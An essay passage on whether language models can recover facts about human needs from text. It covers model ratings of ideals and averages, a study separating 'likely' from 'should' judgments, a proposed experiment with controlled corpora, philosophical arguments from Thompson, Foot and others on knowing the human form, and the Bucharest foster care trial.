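The ideal amount of sleep is also not quite the same as the amount people need, because an ideal is the best amount and people usually need only enough. GPT-4's ideal for exercise was 8.4 hours a week. A woman who exercises for five hours a week falls well short of that, though she may be getting all the exercise her health requires. A test that measures distance from the ideal would classify her as deprived.

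The clearest example of the wrong sort of ideal comes from GPT-4's ratings of dogs. The researchers also gave GPT-4 short descriptions, originally written for Bear and Knobe's participants, and asked it to rate how average and how ideal each thing described was, and how good an example of its kind. A large golden dog that always obeys and loves to cuddle got 7 out of 7 as an ideal and 6.67 as an example of a dog. A medium-sized black dog that sometimes ignores commands and wets the rug got 3.5 as an ideal and 4.83 as an example, although GPT-4 rated it as more average.

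A dog that ignores a command is not defective as a living thing. The ratings reflect what owners want from a pet. Judges at a dog show might likewise give a prize to Thompson's deformed St. Bernard. A learner that took the golden dog as its standard would learn a lot about owners but might miss a dog's need to run about.

A medical example shows how easily a model will supply an ideal when the question makes little sense. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms. For thirst, frequent urination, fatigue and blurred vision, it gave an average recovery time of 9.5 weeks and an ideal of four weeks. Those are classic symptoms of diabetes, which needs treatment and usually lasts for life.

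### "Who is likely" and "who should"

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests six newer models on facts and norms in the same situations. It uses 697 scenarios written with the help of a language model. In each, two candidates, for example for a job interview, have identical qualifications but differ in race, gender, age or social class. The researchers asked the models who was likely to be chosen and, separately, who should be.

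They counted how often each model treated the candidates equally. Their main score is

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

A model's separation score would be close to 1 if it predicted that employers would discriminate but answered that they shouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal answers to 79 per cent of the "should" questions and about 24 per cent of the "likely" ones, for a separation of 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, and the open model Qwen3-32B scored 0.06.

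GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, because it treated the candidates equally in slightly more of its predictions than its decisions. When the candidates differed in race, it predicted different outcomes in only 2 per cent of scenarios. It may have learned that employers discriminate but avoid predicting it, possibly because of its post-training. If so, asking a model directly what usually happens won't always reveal what it has learned.

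The scores also depended on the wording. In 255 scenarios, the "should" question included an instruction to pick one candidate, which made an equal answer harder to give. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. When the models had to pick, all six tended to favour whichever candidate came first. In a separate test with simpler prompts, removing the word "likely" cut the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B from 0.51 to 0.06, although the question still began "In the real world".

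For the two Claude models, the result is still stronger than any from the questions about television or calories. In all six domains, from hiring to criminal justice, they gave different answers about the same two people when the question changed from prediction to decision. But the norm in the test is equal treatment, so a model could get a perfect score by knowing that people discriminate and shouldn't, without knowing anything about what a human being needs.

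A test of needs would have to include a separate question about what a person needs, beyond what she is likely to do and what she should do. For example, a nurse who works nights and has a baby at home is likely to sleep for five hours, and she should get up if the baby cries. But she needs more than five hours' sleep, even on a day when getting up was the right thing to do. A model that had only "likely" and "should" available would get her need for sleep wrong whichever it used.

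### A proposed experiment

No published experiment seems to separate needs from both averages and ideals. The following is a proposal for one.

The experimenter would begin with pairs of claims about people, each matching something people need with something they don't need that is equally common and that writers mention equally often. The examples below are rough guesses about adults and teenagers in the United States. A real study would have to measure how common each thing is and how often writers mention it.

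| Do most people have it or do it? | Do writers often mention it? | Need | Not a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adults need sleep | Adults need a mobile phone |
| Yes | No | Adults need to blink | Adults need to cross their legs |
| No | Yes | Teenagers need eight hours' sleep on school nights | Teenagers need a detox diet |
| No | No | Adults need enough choline, a nutrient found in eggs and liver | Adults need to juggle |

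The experimenter would also match claims by how often people state them, which Hu and colleagues did not measure. They controlled for other factors with a regression, which matching would replace. Each row would need dozens of pairs, with labels based on medical evidence instead of a survey.

The basic score for each row is

recovery = share of needs accepted − share of non-needs accepted

A model that accepts whatever is common would accept everything in the first two rows and nothing in the last two, so it would score 0 in every row. A model that accepts whatever writers often mention would accept everything in the first and third rows and would also score 0, as would a model that accepts everything. A model that accepts all the needs and none of the non-needs would score 1.

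The experimenter would also describe individuals, because accepting the right sentences isn't enough. One man can't fall asleep in a quiet, dark room. Another sleeps well when he can, but prison guards wake him every hour. A third has no mobile phone. The model should find a defect in the first man's ability to sleep and deprivation in the second man's circumstances. It should find neither in the third case, because the man has everything he needs as a human being.

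The experimenter would then change how common the second man's situation is, for example by having the guards wake every prisoner in the country, and check whether the model still called him deprived. The experimenter should also ask separately what is likely to happen to each man, what he should do and what he needs, because a model might otherwise confuse these questions.

The experimenter would give the same items to a base model and its post-trained version, then compare the probabilities each assigns to two endings of the same story, such as "he was worse off without it" and "he was none the worse for it". Both versions should get this test, because a difference in method could otherwise look like an effect of post-training.

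**Controlled corpora.** Large models are trained on too much text for anyone to trace what they learned to particular sentences. An experimenter could therefore train small models from scratch on selected text. The first would be trained on an ordinary corpus, the second on the same corpus without any sentence that says what people need, and the third on a corpus that also omits the passages about what happens to people who go without. Unrelated text would replace the removed material to keep the corpora the same size.

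An even stricter comparison could use invented facts, again about glubbing. Two corpora would each contain stories about villages where nine people in ten glub, and both would use the word equally often. Neither would contain the claim that anybody needs to glub. In the first corpus, people who don't glub fall ill, including strangers who have never heard of glubbing, and recover when they begin. In the second, people who don't glub are unhappy because their neighbours mock them, and they cheer up when they move away.

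The test would be about a woman who lives alone on an island and has never glubbed. A model trained on the first corpus should infer that she is missing something she needs, while one trained on the second should infer that she is fine. Prevalence and frequency of mention are the same in both corpora, so a model that relied on them would give the same answer whichever corpus it was trained on.

These results would count in favour of recovery:

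- The base model scores well above 0 in all four rows of claims.
- Its judgments about individuals stay the same when prevalence changes, and it distinguishes defects from deprivation.
- The small models still identify needs after losing the sentences that state them, but do much worse after losing the passages about people who go without.
- The models trained on the two glubbing corpora reach opposite conclusions about the woman on the island.

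Scores close to 0 once prevalence and mention were matched would be evidence against recovery, as would a model no longer classifying common deprivations as deprivations. If only the post-trained version succeeded, that would not be evidence that the model had recovered needs from the corpus. If both glubbing models answered that the woman needed to glub, they would have failed to distinguish a need from a social expectation.

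If only the small models failed, that would be weaker evidence, because they might be too small to follow the stories. The experimenter would need to check that these models could answer simpler questions, such as who fell ill and who moved away. Success would also be limited evidence, since an illness caused by not glubbing is much easier to recognise than most human deprivation.

Friendship and justice should stay out of the main score because people would dispute the labels. The experimenter could still ask a model about a man who has no friends and says he doesn't mind. If the model had passed the other tests, its answer would deserve more attention than a chatbot's friendly yes, and it would be worth finding out which passages in the corpus the answer depended on.

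## Whether a reader that is not human can know the human form

A chatbot may say that human beings need friends, but it has never had a friend or gone without one. Human readers have that experience, and Thompson argues in his lecture *Apprehending Human Form* that they also know some things about their own form without observing anybody. His argument is narrower than one might expect, and it leaves open how much of this knowledge an outsider could learn from what humans write.

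### From "I" to "human beings"

Thompson is arguing against the view that all knowledge of living things comes from observation. The expert learns about jellyfish by observing them, and dentists learn about teeth in the same way. But he thinks that people can also know about human beings as follows:

1. The idea of a life form doesn't come from experience. People apply it to turnips, tarantulas and slime moulds, which have little in common, and nobody can even describe a tentacle as a tentacle without already using it.
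2. The word "I" refers to whoever is using it. To think about a particular jellyfish, a person must have seen it, found traces of it or heard about it, but she doesn't have to find herself before she can think "I am tired".
3. She can therefore think about the human life form, under the description "the life form I bear", without having observed any humans.
4. She knows some facts about herself without observation, such as that she is hungry or in pain, or what she is doing on purpose.
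5. An individual can be hungry, feel pain, think or act on purpose only if its life form has the capacity for these things.
6. So she can work out from her own case that human beings get hungry, feel pain, think and act on purpose.

Someone might object to the third step that "the life form I bear" might refer to nothing, like "the present king of France". Thompson answers that thinking is something living things do, so anyone who thinks the phrase must bear some life form.

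His main example for the fourth step comes from Anscombe's work on intention. A man gets up from the kitchen table to take a camera upstairs. He knows what he is doing, although he has hardly moved, so there is almost nothing to observe. He could be wrong, for example if he has forgotten that the house has only one floor. But if he is taking the camera upstairs, he knows it, and someone watching him climb the stairs learns the same fact in a different way.

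The fifth step moves from a single person to the whole kind. Thompson says hunger isn't a private peculiarity like a small scar on the forehead. He compares it to long division, which a person who has never learned any method of calculation can't be doing, whatever he does with his pencil.

This comparison works better for thinking than for feelings. A heavy smoker's craving for a cigarette may feel much like hunger, and he can't tell by looking inward that hunger belongs to the human form and the craving doesn't. Thompson could reply that the craving draws on a general human capacity to want things. That seems right, but then the argument shows only that humans have wants, which doesn't distinguish hunger from wanting a cigarette or a phone.

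The argument also gives knowledge of powers rather than needs. Sailors with scurvy could feel their sore gums and exhaustion, but not their need for fresh fruit. People aren't even good judges of how much sleep they need. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues limited some healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The participants' attention kept getting worse, but after the first few days they rated themselves as only slightly sleepier.

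For ethics, Thompson claims only to have made an "opening". He thinks hunger and intentional action show that not all knowledge of the human form is biology, contrary to what some critics assume. So people may also know what good human reasoning is without observing anyone. He doesn't argue in the lecture that they do know this, or that justice is part of good reasoning. He also leaves for another essay the "very difficult problem" of how people grasp practical truth through the customs they grew up with.

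Thompson goes further in a later discussion of Foot, *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*. He holds that the idea that sound human reasoning takes justice into account must be "given to us from inside", not discovered from a close study of human life, and that confidence in it is at some level groundless. His reason is that humans generally do treat considerations of justice as reasons, and that this is part of what makes the human species the sort it is.

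Ometto, in *Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, doubts that this kind of account works. On that account, a rabbit goes after a carrot without knowing that this is what rabbits do, but a person who thinks that promises are to be kept thereby knows something about how human beings live. Ometto argues that nobody has explained how such knowledge enters into her commitment to keeping promises. If he is right, people may be able to act well without any inside knowledge of their life form, and a reader that lacks such knowledge may be missing less than Thompson thinks.

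### A reader with no human form

Thompson thinks the word "human" works rather like "I" in that it refers to whichever life form the thinker bears, so a Martian with the same concept would use it to think about Martians. A language model can write "we humans need sleep" because it has learned from people who write such things, but it isn't human, so it can't pick out the human life form in this way. Its word "human" has to get its reference from the way people use the word, just as most readers can talk about bobcats only because somebody else has seen one.

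If Thompson's premises are true, a language model can't learn about the human form by reflecting on itself, but they leave open whether it can learn the same facts in another way. To rule that out, we would have to add that people can't pass this knowledge on to anyone who doesn't share their form. Thompson doesn't say this in the lecture, and his example of a Martian counts against it. The Martian studies humans from outside and finds out that they think and act on purpose. The human and the Martian have "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known".

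Thompson's reply about the king of France raises a bigger problem for machines, because if only living things think, a language model has no thoughts and so can't know anything about humans. But it couldn't know anything about dogs or aeroplanes either, so the problem isn't specific to the human form. An experimenter can also test whether a model separates needs from non-needs, and whether it draws the right conclusions about Ana, without deciding whether its answers express thoughts.

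### What people can pass on by telling

Philosophers call learning from what others say or write "testimony". It clearly can pass on knowledge that the speaker didn't get by observation. As the man with the camera leaves the table, he can tell his wife what he is doing, and she then knows it too, before there is anything for her to see. A dentist learns that a patient's tooth hurts in the same way.

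Some people are born unable to feel pain. They learn from parents and doctors that other people feel it and that pain protects against injury, and they learn to check their feet for cuts. So they know an important fact about the human form that they couldn't have learned from their own sensations.

A language model that had read everything ever written about loneliness might still not know what it is like to be lonely. Its position would resemble that of Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1982, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something new when she first sees red. But "human beings need friends" is a claim about what happens in a life without friends, and people describe this at length. Having felt lonely probably helps more with recognising loneliness in an unfamiliar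 case, such as a man who insists that he is fine, than with knowing that human beings need friends.

A text-only learner also needs a way to tell whom to trust. David Hume held that people believe testimony because they have found that it usually matches the facts. A text-only learner can't check whether a report matches the facts, because it can compare the report only with other reports.

In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady answers Hume by imagining a Martian community whose reports, as we translate them, regularly turn out to be false. He argues that we would then have no good reason to think that the Martians' utterances were reports or that our translation was right. If so, anyone who understands a language can assume that most of the simple reports in it are true.

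This argument works best for sentences such as "the kettle is hot", because English would break down if people usually said this about cold kettles. But English could easily keep working even if people made many false statements about what girls need, as they did in the nineteenth century.

A speaker doesn't have to believe a statement to pass on knowledge. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because the evidence supports it and her job requires it. Her pupils still learn that humans evolved. Lackey concludes that the reliability of the statement matters more than what the speaker believes. This suggests that a language model could gain knowledge from the many textbooks and leaflets in its corpus that people wrote as part of their jobs, whether or not they believed what they wrote. But the model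 would still have to find out which statements are reliable.

Moral testimony raises a further doubt. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but says that she doesn't understand why. If she did, she could give the reasons herself and apply them to similar cases.

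We can test for the same difference with needs. Suppose a model has learned that children need people who talk or sign with them, and an experimenter describes a deaf girl whose parents talk to her lovingly all day but never sign. A model that had only memorised the sentence might answer that she has what she needs, while one that understood the reason would answer that she may be almost as cut off from language as Ana was. Eleanor heard only her friend's conclusion, but a corpus also contains reasons and examples, so a model has a better chance than she did of understanding what it reads.

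### A library from Mars

Thompson says the mind "goes blank" when we ask what virtue would be in another intelligent form of life. He thinks we know no more about what would count as a reason for action among Martians than about what good eyesight would be for them.

Reading everything that Martians had written would surely help. Their opticians' manuals would describe what Martian opticians test for and correct. Their novels and court reports would show us what Martians offer as reasons. Suppose no character in a Martian novel ever does anything because he promised to, but characters often go to great trouble to finish work that a dead stranger began. We could learn to predict which Martians others would admire and what they would say to someone who left a stranger's work unfinished.

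We still wouldn't know whether finishing a stranger's work was a virtue in Martians or a custom that harmed them, as foot-binding harmed women. We could look for writing about Martians who never took part in it and see whether they fell ill or lived well. This would settle some cases. But some Martian authors might argue that the custom cripples the best of their kind, while others might reply that it makes a good Martian life possible. Each side might give a coherent account of the same facts.

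Thompson thinks humans settle such questions about themselves using their own basic judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason. We don't have the corresponding Martian judgments. We could imitate them after enough reading, but we would be imitating both sides of the argument.

*Character Education, Ethical Naturalism, and the Philosophy of Nature* (Eckert, 2026) quotes a passage of *Natural Goodness* in which Foot also writes about Martians. Her Martians, who don't think in terms of good and bad, land in a rainforest, see that statements of natural history fit the plants and animals there, and begin to talk about living things as we do. So on Foot's account, an outsider could learn what natural goodness is. But her Martians know nothing of humans, so we can't tell from the passage whether they could find out that humans need justice.

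Unlike a reader of the Martian library, a model was shaped by human judgments from the start. Its training may still differ from an upbringing. Thompson says that a parent brings a daughter to see practical truth by "example and precept". A model's training contains plenty of both, but a parent's teaching develops a power that the girl already has as a human being. We can't assume that a model has such a power just because the same sentences went into its training.

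Thompson's comparison between life forms and languages suggests a more modest view of what an outsider can do. A foreign linguist can write a grammar by listening to native speakers, and she may learn to state rules that they follow but can't put into words. If two speakers disagree about a sentence, she can ask more of them, because a language depends on how its speakers use it. A reader of human ethics can't settle disagreements by asking more people, because bound feet wouldn't be good feet even if most people approved of them.

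### Callicles against Foot

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles says that society takes its best and strongest members when they are young and tames them like lions, telling them to be content with equality. He looks forward to a man strong enough to throw off these "spells and charms". He thinks that by nature the strong should have more than the weak, and he cites the Persian king Xerxes' invasion of Greece and his father's invasion of Scythia as examples.

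Thompson treats Callicles as a rival within Foot's theory. Callicles and Foot both think human nature sets a standard for how people should reason about what to do, but they disagree about whether justice is part of that standard. Thompson grants that Callicles might be right about some other species. The question is whether anything outside human moral opinion shows that he is wrong about humans.

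Historical examples are little help in deciding what belongs to the human form. The two Persian invasions that Callicles cites both failed, which weakens his case, but success wouldn't have shown that the kings were right, and neither would more examples of war. Thompson notes that the bloodiness of human history is no evidence against the claim that justice belongs to human reason, just as the deaths of huge numbers of eggs are no evidence against his account of how the umbrella jelly lives. By the same reasoning, a peaceful history wouldn't prove Foot right.

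Facts can still weaken particular arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, both characters assume that wealth, power and pleasure are the goods that matter, and that one person can have more of them only if others have less. The second assumption is at least partly false. Anscombe pointed out that you can make a man fall over by pushing him, but you can't usefully push his hand to make him write a letter or mix concrete. Most people lack the authority, force or charm to get everything they need from others, so they need promises. A visitor from Mars could confirm that people who can rely on one another's promises build more houses, which leaves more for everybody.

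But Callicles can accept all this. His strong man wants other people to keep their promises and build the houses, and then he takes the best one. Anscombe's argument shows that humans need the practice of promising, but not that each person has to keep his promises when he could gain by breaking them.

We could also look at what happens to unjust people. If they tended to sleep badly and die alone, that would support Foot, though Callicles could answer that society had made them feel guilty or that they hadn't been strong enough. If they turned out to be healthy and cheerful, Foot could answer that they still lacked something that belongs to a good human life, as she thinks a healthy man without friends does. She does think that facts bear on such disputes, because she argues in *Immoralism*, the chapter of *Natural Goodness* (2001) about Nietzsche, that he got the facts about human life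 wrong. Levy argues that Foot's theory isn't enough to defend the traditional virtues.

A zoologist can say what taming does to a lion because she can study lions that nobody has tamed. But every human child who survives has grown up with other people and their customs, so there are no untamed humans to compare us with. Anyone who compared the customs of different societies would still have to decide which customs produced sound people, and Callicles and Foot disagree about that.

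Testimony is also a weak guide here because we have no independent way to identify the experts. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but Sarah McGrath stresses in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that we have no comparable check on people who claim to be good judges of right and wrong.

Thompson admits that people's practical judgments come partly from their upbringing, which is what Callicles distrusts, so we can't conclude that only a human can settle the matter. Humans do have a starting point, since most of them find that a promise gives them a reason to act. A model's answer is harder to interpret because it may only reflect post-training.

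### Are claims about needs free of moral opinion?

The hope that a machine could learn ethics from facts about human needs depends on whether it can learn those facts without relying on moral opinions. For iodine, it nearly can. To call iodine a need, we have to assume that a swollen thyroid is bad for a person, but nobody disputes this.

But even a plain fact about needs doesn't settle what anyone should do. *The Natural*, Philosophy Experiments' interview with Foot, takes her example that children are born helpless and need help, and points out that somebody who accepts this but doesn't see why he ought to help may be a bad man without making a mistake in logic. To fault his reasoning, Foot needs a theory on which reasoning well about action already involves some idea of what is good. A model could likewise know what Ana needed and have no view about who should have talked to her.

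Two other philosophers doubted that nature could provide the missing step. David Wiggins criticized theories that give facts about human nature an "unconvincing speaking part" in ethics. If he is right, a model with a complete list of human needs would still have little guidance about how to treat people.

John McDowell thinks ethics neither needs a foundation outside itself nor could have one. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), he imagines a wolf that has acquired reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt in packs, but it can still ask why it should join in, and the fact about wolves doesn't answer that question. In his view, humans learn to see what matters through an ethical upbringing, so non-moral facts wouldn't teach ethics to anyone who lacked that upbringing. A model trained on moral writing might learn to imitate the outlook of well-brought-up people, but it would be relying on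 their moral judgments, which the appeal to needs was supposed to avoid.

Thompson replies that such complaints rest on a mistaken idea of how we know our own life form. Basing ethics on the human form would turn it into a branch of biology if all knowledge of human beings came from biology, but people use the concept of a human being, and know some facts about humans, without doing biology. The judgment that promises are to be kept could therefore be about the human form and still be an ordinary practical judgment.

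This is a good defence of Foot, but it makes her theory less useful for teaching a machine. If people know from the inside that justice belongs to sound human reasoning, nobody can learn it from a neutral description of how they live. The facts that a model could learn without moral opinion, such as those about iodine and sleep, have little bearing on justice. Thompson defends justice with facts that he thinks people know only by making practical judgments. Facts about friendship fall somewhere between these two kinds.

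Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, argues that on a theory of this kind moral truths are still natural, even though science can't discover the relevant aspects of human nature. That may be right, but a learner can't use a natural fact it can't discover. Jordan (2016), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, regards the appeal to groundless norms as a weakness in the theory. It is a weakness for the learner, since Callicles can call his own convictions groundless too.

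Writing may also change some of the facts it describes. Congdon argues in *Changing Our Nature* that when people find new ways to describe what a good life requires, they sometimes change what it requires. Before the 1970s, for example, English had no common term for sexual harassment. Women suffered from it anyway, but the name helped them demand workplaces free of it, and it now seems reasonable to say that a working life without such protection lacks something important. If Congdon is right, a model trained on old books could be out of date about what people need, as well as about what they say they need.

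### Babies in Bucharest

For some needs, we have evidence that depends very little on what people believe. The best example is a trial with young children in Romania. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the government encouraged parents who couldn't cope to leave their children in state institutions, and more than 100,000 children were living in them when his rule ended in 1989. The children usually had food and shelter, but a few staff working in shifts looked after many of them and often had little time to talk or play with them.

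Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues reported the trial in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007). They began with 136 children in Bucharest institutions, most of them under two and a half. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project recruited and supported, and half to stay in the usual care. They also tested 72 children who had always lived with their own families. The table gives average scores on tests of mental development, on which the general population averages about 100.

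| Group | Score at 3½ years | Score at 4½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Always with their own family | 103.4 | 109.3 |

The comparison between institutional and foster care is valuable because the children were assigned at random. Otherwise, healthier or more responsive babies might have been more likely to find a family, and their better scores would have told us little about foster care. Foster care raised the average score by about eight points. The researchers didn't keep anybody in an institution for the sake of the trial, and many of the children assigned to usual care left during the study. The researchers still counted them in that group, so the true benefit may be larger.

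The much larger gap between the foster children and those who had always lived with their families is harder to explain. It probably reflects the time the foster children had spent in institutions, but they may also have differed from the start, for example in birth weight or their mothers' health during pregnancy.

Later tests of the same children bear directly on Ana's case. *Effect of Foster Care on Young Children's Language Learning* (Windsor et al., 2011) found that children who joined a foster family by about 15 months had language skills similar to those of other children their age. Children who moved after their second birthday had delays as severe as those of children in institutions. The researchers didn't randomly assign the age at which children moved, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it fits what we know about how children learn to speak.

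These results show that young children need something that the foster families gave them and the institutions mostly didn't. We can't tell from the results what it was, because life in a family changed many things at once. A child in a foster home heard more talk, had the same adults around every day, and shared them with fewer other children. The results also count against the idea that only a child's own parents can meet this need, since the foster parents were usually strangers to the child.

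The trial also makes a value judgment by treating lower test scores as a harm, but this judgment isn't controversial. Callicles admires intelligence, and Foot would agree that a child is worse off if neglect has made it harder for her to think or speak. An experimenter can therefore use the result to label a test item without taking sides between them.

A similar trial couldn't settle their disagreement. Suppose researchers could assign some children to a just upbringing and others to one that taught them to take whatever they could. The researchers could later measure each child's income, health and number of friends. They would then have to decide for themselves whether a rich and lonely cheat had done better than a poor and popular honest man, because no measurement could determine that.

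A language model would learn about both the Bucharest trial and the official case for the institutions from text. The trial deserves more trust, because its scores would have shown no difference if foster care had made none, whereas an official could praise the institutions however the children fared. A model that took this into account could give one carefully reported trial more weight than a large amount of official praise.

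Few human needs have evidence as good as the evidence for sleep. Researchers can restrict a volunteer's sleep for two weeks, but they can't assign adults to years without friends. They have to compare people who already have few friends with people who have many, and these groups often also differ in health, income and temperament. Illness can make people lose friends, so if lonely people die younger, loneliness may not be the only cause. Long-term studies that adjust for people's earlier health can reduce this problem, but they can't remove it.
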